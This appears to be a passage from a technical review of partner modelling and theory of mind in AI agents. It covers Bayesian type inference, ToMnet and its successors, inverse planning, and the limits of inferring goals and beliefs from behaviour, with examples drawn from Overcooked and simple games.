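Real models are sometimes wrong. If Row's model identifies either kind of Column correctly with probability q, Row earns 1.05q − 0.05 on average by following it, or 0.79 when q is 0.8. When q is below 11/21, or about 0.52, Row earns more by ignoring the model and choosing D.

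Row also needs time to use what it learns. If Row can identify Column only by watching it play, and they play once, Row learns too late to respond. If they play ten rounds, Row can choose D in the first for an expected payoff of 0.5, see what Column does, and match it in the other nine. Row's expected total is then 9.5, compared with 5 for always choosing D.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) reports the same issue in Overcooked-AI. When the agent could act too quickly, it settled on a policy that didn't depend on its partner's skills. An agent that can do most of the cooking itself gains little from learning what its partner is good at.

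### Counting actions and comparing types

The simplest way to model a partner is to count its past choices. If Column has chosen C in c of n rounds, Row can estimate the chance of C next time as (c + 1)/(n + 2), which starts at one half and moves towards the observed frequency. This needs only a record of the same agent in the same situation. It makes few assumptions about what kind of agent Column is, so it still works fairly well when Column is unusual, but it learns slowly and is no help in a new situation. It also ignores how Column reacts to Row's moves. If Row alternates between cooperating and defecting against tit-for-tat, a count will put the chance of cooperation at about one half, although tit-for-tat always copies Row's last move.

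Bayesian updating over a list of types learns faster. Row starts with a list of possible types of Column and a probability for each. After each action by Column, Row multiplies each type's probability by the chance that the type would take that action, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the list has two types, equally likely at first: a steady Column that chooses C 99% of the time and a wayward one that chooses C 30% of the time. The table shows Row's estimate of the probability that Column will choose C next. Row should choose C when this estimate is above 0.52.

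| What Row has seen | Estimate from counting | Estimate from the list of types |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| One C | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| One D | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Fifteen Cs and five Ds | 0.73 | 0.32 |

After a single D, Row assigns a 98.6% probability to facing the wayward type. It can learn this quickly because the developer has given it a full description of how each type behaves.

The last row of the table shows what can happen with a partner whose type isn't on the list. Suppose Column chooses C 75% of the time. The steady type would almost never produce five Ds in twenty rounds, so Row becomes about 97% sure that Column is wayward, and more data of the same kind makes it surer. Row therefore chooses D and earns 0.25 per round, whereas C would have earned 0.725. A simple safeguard is to add the counting model to the list as another type. In this example, that type would have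 more than 99% of the probability after the twenty rounds.

Developers can also learn the list from data. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, a system that does this for a version of Overcooked. A neural network compresses recordings of many agents into embeddings, short lists of numbers that summarise behaviour, and a clustering algorithm groups the embeddings into types. The cooperating agent then trains with simulated partners of each type. During a game, TALENTS predicts the partner's next action under each type and shifts weight towards the types whose predictions were accurate.

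TALENTS adds one step to the Bayesian method. After each update, it takes a fixed share of the total weight and spreads it evenly over the types. With two types and a share of 10%, neither weight can fall below 5%, so the system can revise its prediction quickly if the partner changes strategy. Without this step, a long run of evidence for one type can take an equally long run of contrary evidence to undo. When the experimenters swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version without this step failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

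TALENTS scored higher than a single agent trained against the same population in three of four kitchens, though by only about 1% in one of them. It scored lower in the fourth, where training with unskilled partners gave it little reward to learn from. In a study with 119 people, teams that included TALENTS scored higher than teams with either of two other agents.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* argues that with an entirely new partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest strategy it knows. But the mathematical guarantee behind this claim concerns errors in predicting actions, and the strategy that best predicts a partner may still lead the agent to the wrong response. This happened to Row when Column chose C 75% of the time, because the wayward type predicted Column better than Row's other type did.

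### The ToMnet

Learned embeddings of other agents became prominent through the ToMnet, a system that Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built at DeepMind. Earlier systems mostly relied on a hand-written account of how agents choose, usually as imperfect planners pursuing a goal. The ToMnet had to learn how to model agents from their behaviour alone. It consists of three neural networks:

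1. The character network reads recordings of an agent's past episodes, turns each into an embedding and adds them up. The result describes what the agent is generally like.
2. The mental-state network reads the current episode so far, together with the character embedding, and produces a second embedding for whatever is specific to the moment.
3. The prediction network takes both embeddings and the current situation. It outputs probabilities for the agent's next action, for the objects it will pick up and for the places it will visit.

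Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the three networks together across many agents. In each training example, the ToMnet received a few episodes from one unlabelled agent and had to predict what that agent would do in a new episode. Since the agent varied between examples, the ToMnet could not succeed by memorising one agent's habits. Its parameters came to encode what the agents had in common, while the embeddings encoded how each agent differed from the others. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn about a new agent.

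In the simplest ToMnet experiment, each agent chose among five actions at random, with its own fixed probabilities. Most agents in one population strongly preferred a single action, while agents in another spread their choices widely. Given how a population was generated, the ideal estimate of an action's probability is (α + k)/(5α + n), where k is the number of times the action was seen in n observations and α is small if agents have strong preferences. Seeing an action once should raise its estimated probability from 0.2 to 0.96 when α is 0.01, but only to 0.25 when α is 3. The ToMnet learned to approximate the ideal estimates for whichever population it trained on.

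The network also predicted less accurately when tested on agents from a different population. Embeddings tend to fail this way with unfamiliar partners. A network trained only on agents that behave predictably will observe one action and predict the next with near certainty, even if the new agent is choosing nearly at random.

The best-known experiment is a version of the false-belief test on a grid. The agent could see only a 5-by-5 window around itself. It passed its favourite object but had to reach a separate target before going back for it. As it reached the target, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the agent could see the swap, it became much less likely to turn back towards the old location, but if the swap happened out of view, it turned back as if nothing had changed.

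The ToMnet's input included the whole grid and every swap. If it had treated agents as having the same information, it would have predicted a change of course whether or not they could see the swap. Instead, it predicted a clear change when the swap was in view and much less of one when it wasn't, although it still predicted slight reactions to some unseen swaps. The pattern held even when the training data contained no swaps.

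This is weaker evidence of theory of mind than it may seem. A network could make the same predictions without representing anyone's beliefs, by learning that agents respond to what is near them and otherwise continue what they were doing. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that such predictions can arise simply from observing competent agents that have a limited view, and they don't credit the architecture, which they call straightforward. They also trained a version to output the agents' beliefs, but it had to learn from the agents' own reports of where they thought the objects were, which real partners seldom provide. The ToMnet only observed agents acting alone, and nothing depended on its predictions, so the experiments could show literal theory of mind at most.

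### What the ToMnet's successors changed

Later systems act on their predictions. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) puts a ToMnet inside a team member that has only a partial view. A planner uses the ToMnet's embeddings to generate likely futures for the agent and its teammates. The agent replans only when events depart from its current plan, which cut planning by about two-thirds with little loss of reward.

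They tested the agent in an Overcooked-AI kitchen with the usual reward of 20 per soup. When it had four recordings of games with the same type of teammate, it earned 23.5 per episode, compared with 14.2 for an agent whose planner knew only its own role and 42 for a pair of agents trained together. Without the recordings, the agent had to form its embedding during the first 100 steps of the episode, and it earned 12.5, no better than the agent whose planner knew only its own role. Yet in a separate test, the network needed only about 40 steps of earlier play to predict a teammate's next action as well as it ever would, so good predictions were not enough for the planner to do well. The teammates also had roles that the agent had met in training, so the results don't cover new kinds of teammate.

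*ToM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to language models. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to summarise its partner's likely reasoning in ten vectors before reasoning about its own move. During training, the partner is a copy of the same model, so the researchers can extract vectors from the partner's actual reasoning and train the agent to match them. The agent never receives the game's reward in training.

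| Agent in Overcooked-AI | Average score over three kitchens |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 94.7 |
| Model trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Model trained to produce the vectors | 106.7 |
| Untrained model given its partner's real intention and next action | 117.7 |

The vectors produced a gain of 12 points, compared with 23 for perfect information. Sivakumaran and colleagues suggest that vectors did better than words because a vector can hold several possibilities at once, while a sentence tends to commit the agent to one guess. The trained agent also improved with partners from other model families, by 17 points on average with GPT-5.4. But it still picked its partner's next action correctly from six options only 64% of the time, up from 55% before training.

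### Hypotheses in words

Words can work better if the agent keeps several guesses and checks them against behaviour. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent around GPT-4 that writes its partner models in plain English. It looks at the history of a game and proposes a hypothesis, such as that the other player always plays rock. It then uses each of its best hypotheses to predict the other player's next move and updates the hypothesis's score, V:

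new V = V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Here r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Once a hypothesis scores above 0.7, the agent uses it to plan. A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to pass that threshold, with its score rising to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. One mistake lowers a perfect score of 1 to 0.4, so the agent drops a hypothesis quickly when the other player changes strategy. The rule works less well with erratic players, because a hypothesis that is right 80% of the time has an average score of 0.6, which is below the threshold.

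The method needs no recordings of other agents, but developers have to write the rules of the game and the prompts by hand. It doesn't rely on a fixed list of partner types, but it fails with an unusual partner if the language model can't produce a description that predicts the partner's behavior well. Until the model finds one, the agent acts on its latest guess and may score poorly. In Running With Scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors played on a grid, the agent earned nothing or lost points while gathering information, then earned high rewards once a hypothesis had passed the threshold. The search also takes computing time. With the standard settings, each use of the module takes eight calls to the language model before a hypothesis passes and two afterwards.

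Cross and colleagues compared their agent with one that had the same prompts and planning structure but no theory-of-mind module. The full agent did better in all nine two-player Running With Scissors scenarios, and it did worse when they removed hypothesis scoring. GPT-4 could find the right hypothesis by reasoning alone, but not reliably. Each result comes from only five episodes. Current models may also need less help.

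In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a reinforcement learning method called OPRE earned more overall. Cross and colleagues point out that fixed rules such as tit-for-tat can do well in this game without identifying the other player, and that OPRE probably moved around the grid more efficiently. A partner model helped less in this game, and the time the agent lost walking reduced its earnings more.

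### Partner models that arise from reward alone

An agent may also form a model of its partner without a dedicated module. A recurrent neural network carries a memory, called its hidden state, from one time step to the next. Training can shape the hidden state to store information about the partner if remembering it leads to more reward. In Weis and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents that learned to identify their opponents relied on memory in a similar way.

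Mon-Williams and colleagues tested this in Overcooked-AI. They trained a small recurrent network to maximise the number of soups, with partners who differed in how often they could act on each of two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. They also gave the agent an action that set its partner's job. A partner who was fast at serving needed a different assignment from one who was fast at preparing, so knowing the partner's skills was valuable.

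They compared the agent with three others:

- A network without memory showed whether the agent needed to remember anything.
- A recurrent network trained with a single partner showed whether it needed variety.
- A recurrent network trained with all the partners, but unable to assign jobs, showed whether influence mattered.

Across five kitchens, the full agent delivered more soup with unfamiliar partners than the memoryless network or the one trained with a single partner did. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at.

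The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a partner's speed from the network's hidden states. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than one trained on random numbers. They improved as the agent gained experience of its partner, and they did best on the full agent. They did much worse on the agent that could not assign jobs, worse even than on the agent that had trained with only one partner. This fits the arithmetic of the assurance game, in which remembering information about a partner is of little benefit to an agent that can't do much with it.

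Probes can show that a network's memory contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Even the agent trained with one partner carried information about other partners' speeds, probably because a slow partner affects the kitchen in ways that any memory would record. Comparing probe results between agents is therefore more informative than the accuracy of any one probe. But the partner of the agent without influence changed jobs on a schedule, so the agents with and without influence saw different behaviour, which could also explain the differences between them. Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained and tested the probes on the same partners in different episodes, so the results don't show that the same encoding extends to new speeds.

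The agent's behaviour supports the probe results. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one who had the opposite strengths. Soup production fell and then recovered, and the agent reversed the jobs it assigned. About half of its training episodes had included similar changes, so it had learned to revise its initial assessment of a partner.

The researchers also trained "blind" agents that could perceive only their own position, direction and what they were holding, so they never saw their partners. With partners that ranged from competent to almost entirely random, these agents delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues don't report probe results for this experiment, so it shows that the agents coped with different partners,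 but not what they stored about them.

### Explicit against implicit models

Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that this kind of social skill doesn't necessarily require a specialised architecture. Other researchers doubt that training on reward is dependable. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent trained with many partners often settles on a generalist policy, which works passably with all of them without adapting to any. Such a policy is easy to learn, whereas adapting requires several strategies and a memory that distinguishes between partners. Both views can be right, because the agent in Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchens could assign jobs with a single action, which made adapting unusually easy and well rewarded.

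Ni and colleagues built a system that explicitly predicts its partner's actions. They grouped the training partners by how well they worked together, trained a specialist agent for each group, and trained networks to predict a partner's next high-level action, such as picking up an onion. During a game, these predictions determine which specialist plays. The system matched or beat a single generalist in six of seven Overcooked kitchens when agents could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. In the hardest kitchen, its advantage grew with the number of training partners. Performance fell when the researchers removed the selection step.

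It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from modelling partners, because the system has several specialists while the generalist is one network, and the system's predictors learn from labels for the partner's actions that the generalist never receives. The other measured gains raise similar questions. Sivakumaran and colleagues compare their trained model with an untrained one and with one trained to use words, but not with one given the same amount of training on the game's reward. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not test an agent with an explicit module, so we don't know whether one would have done even better.

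A fair comparison would vary only the module and its training signal. Both agents would have the same training partners, amount of experience, observations and access to earlier episodes, and after training they would be tested with the same unfamiliar partners. Their networks would be similar in size and use similar computing time per move.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In its version of Overcooked, two cooks must agree on one of three recipes without talking, and each recipe needs an ingredient from both. The researchers trained several kinds of agent in two ways, first with fixed partners that didn't respond to them and then with partners that adapted. They tested the agents with unfamiliar adaptive partners.

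| Agent | Explicit partner model | Success after training with fixed partners | Success after training with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | No | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | Yes, predicts the partner's observations and actions | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMx, a variant of LIAM | Yes | 35% | 92% |
| PACE | Yes, learns to identify the partner | 56% | 83% |

Changing the training partners improved every agent in the table by 20 to 57 percentage points. The explicit models made less difference and didn't consistently help. With adaptive training partners, the generalist did better than two of the three agents that had an explicit model.

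The ranking of the agents is less certain than the effect of training. Biswas and colleagues tested each kind of agent with partners that shared its architecture, so the generalist and LIAM faced different partners, and one set may have been easier to work with. The comparison between the two kinds of training avoids this problem because each agent faced the same partners after both. A developer with a limited budget would therefore have better evidence for improving the training partners than for adding a module.

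### Self-play and private conventions

The easiest training partner to obtain for an agent is a copy of itself or another learner that trains alongside it. Self-play means training only with such partners. It can produce excellent teams, but their members often can't work with other partners. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work well with a partner the agent never met in training.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four signals, A to D. Bob sees the signal and either guesses the number or declines to guess. They score 1 if he is right, −1 if he is wrong and 0 if he declines. Both then learn the number, and they play 16 rounds. There are 24 one-to-one codes between numbers and signals, and any of them works perfectly if both players use it, so self-play rewards whichever code a pair happens to find.

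A pair trained together scores 16. If Bob instead meets an Alice with an unrelated code, he will interpret one signal in four correctly on average, scoring 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per round, or −8 in total. He would do better never to guess, and much better to learn her code as they play. If he declines to guess the first time he sees each signal and remembers the number it stood for, he will score about 12.

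Researchers detect private conventions by training several teams separately with the same algorithm and then exchanging their members. The average score of the mixed teams is called the cross-play score. Biswas and colleagues did this with nine agents that had learned alongside their partners in the three-recipe kitchen. The agents succeeded every time with their own partners and 18.75% of the time with the others. Agents that had settled on the same recipe often failed together too, so the choice of recipe did not explain all the failures. The agents had apparently come to rely on details of their training partners' behaviour that were irrelevant to the cooking.

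One remedy is to freeze the training partners, because a partner that can't learn can't help invent a private code. The adaptive partners in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues could respond to what happened during a game, but their underlying policies stayed fixed while the agent learned. Agents trained this way lost 5 to 28 percentage points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 81 for the co-trained agents. The protection depends on the first partners in the chain, which the researchers designed by hand to contain no private codes. In a study with 25 people, the researchers' agent completed 79.6% of deliveries, compared with 52.0% for PACE. It also improved from one episode to the next as it gained experience with its partner.

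Another remedy is to train an agent with a large and varied pool of partners, which researchers create by changing the random seed, saving agents at different stages of training or giving them slightly different rewards. In the signalling game, a single agent trained this way did about as well as Ni and colleagues' system when the pool was small. The agent fell behind as the pool grew, because no fixed way of reading the signals suits many different codes.

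Training an agent with a copy of itself doesn't always lead to private conventions. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained their agent only with a copy of its own model, and it still improved when paired with GPT-5.4. Their training rewarded the agent for matching what its partner was thinking, not for the team's score, so the pair earned no extra reward by inventing a code.

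## Inferring the goals, preferences and beliefs behind behaviour

Most of the partner models described so far predict an agent's behaviour from its own past actions or from the behaviour of similar agents. This works in familiar situations. Suppose a cook has always fetched onions from the left shelf, but today that shelf is empty. A model based only on her past actions predicts that she will go left. Someone who knows that she is making onion soup and that she can see the shelf is empty expects her to look elsewhere. Knowing an agent's goal helps to predict what it will do in many situations, including ones in which it has never been observed.

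Economists use preferences in the same way. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had varied so little that researchers could not tell from past sales how people would respond to a much lower one. Instead, they used car owners' choices under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then calculated what owners would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

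### Inverse planning step by step

Planning starts from a goal and works out which actions serve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and asks which goals would make them sensible. An observer can do this in five steps:

1. List the goals the other agent might have, and give each a prior, which is its probability before any observation.
2. For each goal, work out the value of every action the agent could take. This usually requires a planning algorithm.
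3. Convert the values into probabilities, on the assumption that the agent usually but not always picks the best action.
4. Use the action the agent actually took to update the probability of each goal, as Row did with its list of types. The results are the posterior probabilities.
5. Predict the next action by working out what the agent would do under each goal, weighted by the posterior.

The third step normally uses this formula:

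P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. Researchers call this model of choice noisy rationality.

Row's list required a developer to describe how each type behaves. In inverse planning, the observer works that out from the goal.

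Suppose an agent is heading for either A or B, and an observer considers them equally likely. At each step the agent can move towards A or B, and a step towards its actual destination is worth 1 more to it than a step towards the other. The agent takes two steps towards A.

| | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a step towards A if the goal is A | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Chance of a step towards A if the goal is B | 0.12 | 0.38 |
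| Posterior for A after one step | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Posterior for A after two steps | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Each step multiplies the odds in favour of A by exp(β), which is 7.4 when β is 2 and 1.6 when β is 0.5. The observer sees the same two steps in both cases, so the difference in certainty comes entirely from the assumed rationality. With a β of 0.5, the agent would have to take eight steps towards A before the observer was 98% sure.

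An observer that sets β too high will be overconfident. If the agent's true β is 0.5 and the observer assumes 2, it will be 98% sure of A after two steps but wrong 27% of the time. The observer can instead estimate β from episodes in which the goal is known, or treat β as unknown too. If it considers 2 and 0.5 equally likely, it will be 88% sure of A after the same two steps.

β also means little without the scale of the values it multiplies. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, points out that rescaling the rewards can be equivalent to changing the noise. If a developer doubles every value and halves β, the predictions stay the same, so β can't be copied from one system to another.

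### When the other agent is mistaken

An action's value to an agent depends on the agent's beliefs, which may be false, so an observer needs to consider combinations of goals and beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a formula for this that multiplies the prior probability of a goal by the probability of the beliefs, given what the agent could have observed, and by the probability of each action, given that goal and those beliefs.

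*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) shows how an observer who ignores a person's beliefs can misread their behaviour. A diner starts in a room from which they can see only an open Chinese restaurant. They walk through two more rooms, see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, turn back and eat at the Chinese one. An observer who assumes the diner knew about the closure would find the detour pointless and might attribute it to indecision. The detour makes sense if the diner wanted Japanese food and expected the restaurant to be open.

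The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, 20 hypotheses about the diner's preferences, starting at 5% each. When they asked the model directly for its conclusions, it gave the correct hypothesis a probability of only 1.2%. They then had the model estimate only how likely each action was under each hypothesis, and updated the probabilities with Bayes' rule, which raised the correct hypothesis to 48.4%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner still turned back, the same method gave that hypothesis 0.3%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may need less help. Two other prompting methods became more confident that the diner preferred Chinese food, which was the last thing the diner chose.

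### What behaviour cannot separate

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. Inverse planning is a Bayesian approach to inverse reinforcement learning.

Inverse reinforcement learning can work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million trips from Google Maps to learn how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. But any behaviour has several possible explanations, and more data of the same kind does not necessarily narrow them down.

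Preferences and beliefs are hard to separate because they jointly determine an action. Suppose someone has swapped the mugs and glasses in an office kitchen, and a colleague opens the cupboard that now holds the glasses. She may want a glass and know about the swap, or want a mug and not know. If she is equally likely to want either, and equally likely to know or not, both explanations remain equally probable, so an observer can't tell from her choice of cupboard which she wants. The observer could learn more from whether she was there during the swap, or from what she does after opening the door.

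An agent's behaviour can contain far less information than an observer needs to infer its preferences and beliefs. With 10 situations and 3 actions, a policy consists of 20 independent probabilities, two for each situation. The observer would have to infer 30 rewards, one for each action in each situation, and another 270 numbers for the agent's beliefs about what follows each action. The observer therefore has to assume some of these numbers. Preferences are easier to infer if the agent's beliefs are assumed to be accurate, and beliefs are easier to infer if its preferences are known. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and used their choice of serve direction to estimate how they thought each direction affected their chances.

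Even an observer who knows an agent's beliefs may not be able to identify its rewards. Someone who walks to work through a park may enjoy the park or may just be taking the shortest route. Watching the same walk repeatedly won't show which, but seeing which way they go after a shorter street opens might. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general result that a family of rewards leads to the same policy, so an observer can't tell them apart however much data they have on that policy. These rewards can lead to different policies when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust report a proof that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, by watching the agent in two environments that work differently enough.

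Errors in planning are a harder problem to solve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. The paper proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a chess player who gives away her queen may want to win and be playing badly, or want to lose and be playing well.

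It might seem reasonable to choose the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. At least three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person has no preferences and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they did, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of what they did, and always picks the worst action.

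Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation is probably more complex than these because it has to describe human biases in detail. They do prove that reversing both the reward function and the planner produces an equally good explanation of similar complexity. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Since people can judge what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a sensible wish or a mistake.

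This ambiguity matters when an agent tries to help a person, but not when it only needs to predict what they will do. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves every predicted action unchanged, but an agent that acted on the reversed reward function would do the opposite of what the person wants.

Noisy rationality, one possible assumption about the planner, fails when people repeat the same mistake. Suppose someone wants to eat healthily but gives in and buys a doughnut every morning. The formula treats each purchase as a separate choice with fresh random noise. With a β of 2 and a value gap of 1, each purchase raises the odds that she really prefers doughnuts by a factor of 7.4, and ten purchases raise them by a factor of almost 500 million.

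Knowing a competent agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that correctly predicts the results of two treatments in its usual patients. A new group of patients also takes a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The researchers construct two sets of beliefs that fit everything the AI has seen and done. Under one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. An observer who knows that the AI wants the best outcome therefore still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

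Bellot and colleagues derive a condition under which an observer can rule out an action in such cases. This condition is easier to meet if the state that the change imposes, here the blood pressure level, was already common in the original environment. Inferring an agent's goals therefore lets an observer predict its behaviour in more situations than a record of its past actions would, but the predictions become less reliable as the new situation departs from the old ones.

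### Inferring who is doing what

Cooks sharing a kitchen all want to finish the meal, but they may not know which job each of the others has taken on. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method for this problem called Bayesian Delegation. Each agent keeps a probability for every possible allocation of agents to sub-tasks. With two cooks and two sub-tasks, such as chopping a tomato and chopping a lettuce, there are four allocations. The cooks divide the work in two of them and do the same job together in the other two.

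The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It gives a probability of zero to any allocation that includes a sub-task nobody can start yet, and favours allocations whose sub-tasks take less time.
2. After each move, it multiplies the probability of each allocation by exp(β × value) for every cook's action, where the value measures progress on the sub-task assigned to that cook.
3. It picks the most probable allocation and plans its next action. If the cooks have different sub-tasks, it predicts the other's movements and plans around them. If they share one, it works out a joint plan for both and carries out its own part.

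Suppose the four allocations start out equally likely, β is 2, and a step in the right direction is again worth 1 more than a step in the wrong one. If one cook steps towards the tomato and the other towards the lettuce, the probability of the matching division of work rises from 25% to 78%. The probability of each allocation in which they share a job falls to about 10%, and that of the opposite division falls to about 1%. Both cooks use the same public evidence, including their own moves, so they tend to settle on the same allocation without talking.

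Wang and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table shows the average number of time steps the cooks took to finish a dish when they all used the same method.

| Method | Starts with informed probabilities | Updates from actions | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | Yes | Yes | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Fixed Beliefs | Yes | No | 37.6 | 41.3 |
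| Uniform Priors | No | Yes | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Greedy | Ignores other cooks | No | 71.1 | 75.9 |

The informed starting probabilities made more difference than the updates. Updating saved only about two steps with two cooks, because the state of the kitchen already suggested a sensible division of work. With three cooks, who had more ways to obstruct each other, it saved about seven. When the researchers mixed cooks that used different methods, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps, only slightly fewer than its nearest alternatives, Uniform Priors (48.8) and Fixed Beliefs (50.0).

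The researchers also asked 45 people to watch short scenes and judge what each cook was doing. Of the five methods tested, Bayesian Delegation matched these judgements best, even without training on human data. One weakness is that an agent can't tell when it has finished its part of a shared job, such as when a cook has passed the lettuce across a counter and should move on.

*Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020) tested a similar idea with 111 human participants. The agent assumes its teammate is equally likely to choose any sub-task, simulates how the teammate would carry out each one, and compares the simulations with the teammate's last move. If both seem to be pursuing the same sub-task and the teammate is closer to it, the agent chooses another.

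People scored about 122 points more per game with this agent than with an otherwise similar one that ignored their intentions. A dish was worth at most 150 points, so the gain was roughly one promptly served dish per game of 500 time steps. Pairs of people still scored highest. The agent's advantage was greatest in kitchens where the jobs were far apart, because two cooks who go after the same job waste more time there.

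In simulations with three or four cooks, each additional cook that inferred intentions raised the score, and the benefit was larger in bigger teams. The researchers ran only two games per kitchen for each four-cook team, so this result is less certain.

Both methods rely on researchers to list the sub-tasks. The cooks infer their teammates' intentions, but because they can see the whole kitchen, they don't have to work out whether a teammate is mistaken about where things are.

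### What later systems add

Work since 2025 has reduced how much developers have to specify by hand. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely an action is under each hypothesis about a person's goal and belief, then picks the hypothesis that best explains the whole sequence of actions. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes AutoToM, which also selects which mental states to consider and how they depend on one another, whereas earlier systems needed a separate structure for each family of questions. These methods are designed to answer questions about what someone wants or believes, so their success is evidence of literal but not yet functional theory of mind.

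*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that keeps its own beliefs separate from what it thinks the other agent believes, and considers the other agent's likely actions before choosing its own. In one test, two agents had to swap corners on a three-by-three grid. Two agents without this method both headed for the centre, collided and got stuck, whereas an agent with it went around. In another test, both agents knew about the same apple, and the agent with the method left it to the other and found a second one.

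These are small demonstrations, and the first used a weak baseline. The ordinary agent assumed that the other agent moved at random, so any model that expected the other agent to head for its goal could have prevented the collision. The tests show that prediction helps, but they don't isolate the benefit of keeping two sets of beliefs.

Another problem is explaining where beliefs come from. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, object that Bayesian models generally take beliefs as given or vary only what a person can see. Suppose Sam sees a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She will expect chocolate, unless a friend she trusts has told her to ignore the label. To infer her belief, an observer has to know what information she received, in what order, from whom, and how much she trusted it. Gurney and Marsella propose a formal model that tracks this history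 and whose output could be used in inverse planning. Their program shows that the model is consistent, but the model's predictions about human reasoning still need testing.

### Agents with a reason to mislead

Inverse planning normally assumes that an agent acts to achieve its goals directly, and not to influence what an observer concludes. When interests conflict, an agent may gain by hiding its preferences. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller asks for 80. If she accepts, she gains 20. If she refuses, the seller may lower the price to 60, which would give her 40, or the talks may end. Refusing is better for her if the chance of a second offer is above one half.

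A seller who relies on simple inverse planning will take the refusal as evidence that the item is worth less than 80 to the buyer. If the seller then lowers the price, the bluff is profitable. A seller who rarely makes a second offer gives buyers less reason to bluff, so their refusals become more informative. But this seller also misses sales to buyers who value the item at between 60 and 80.

A costly signal can help because it is an action that would be too expensive to fake. It distinguishes two kinds of agent only if one gains more from being believed than the signal costs, while the other gains less. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, use costly gifts in this way. In one of their games, Alice can pay 1 to give Bob 3, or keep her money. She may be one of three types:

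- A selfish player cares only about her own payoff.
- An altruist values Bob's payoff as much as her own.
- A reciprocator values Bob's payoff in proportion to how confident she is that he is a reciprocator too.

Bob starts by giving the reciprocator a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. Suppose players do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time. The table shows what Bob should believe after Alice's first move.

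| | Selfish | Altruist | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she moves | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| After she keeps the money | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| After she gives | 2% | 33% | 66% |

A gift almost rules out selfishness, but it doesn't help an observer tell an altruist from a reciprocator, because both would give. In simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, agents likewise recognised selfish players quickly but took longer to tell reciprocators from altruists.

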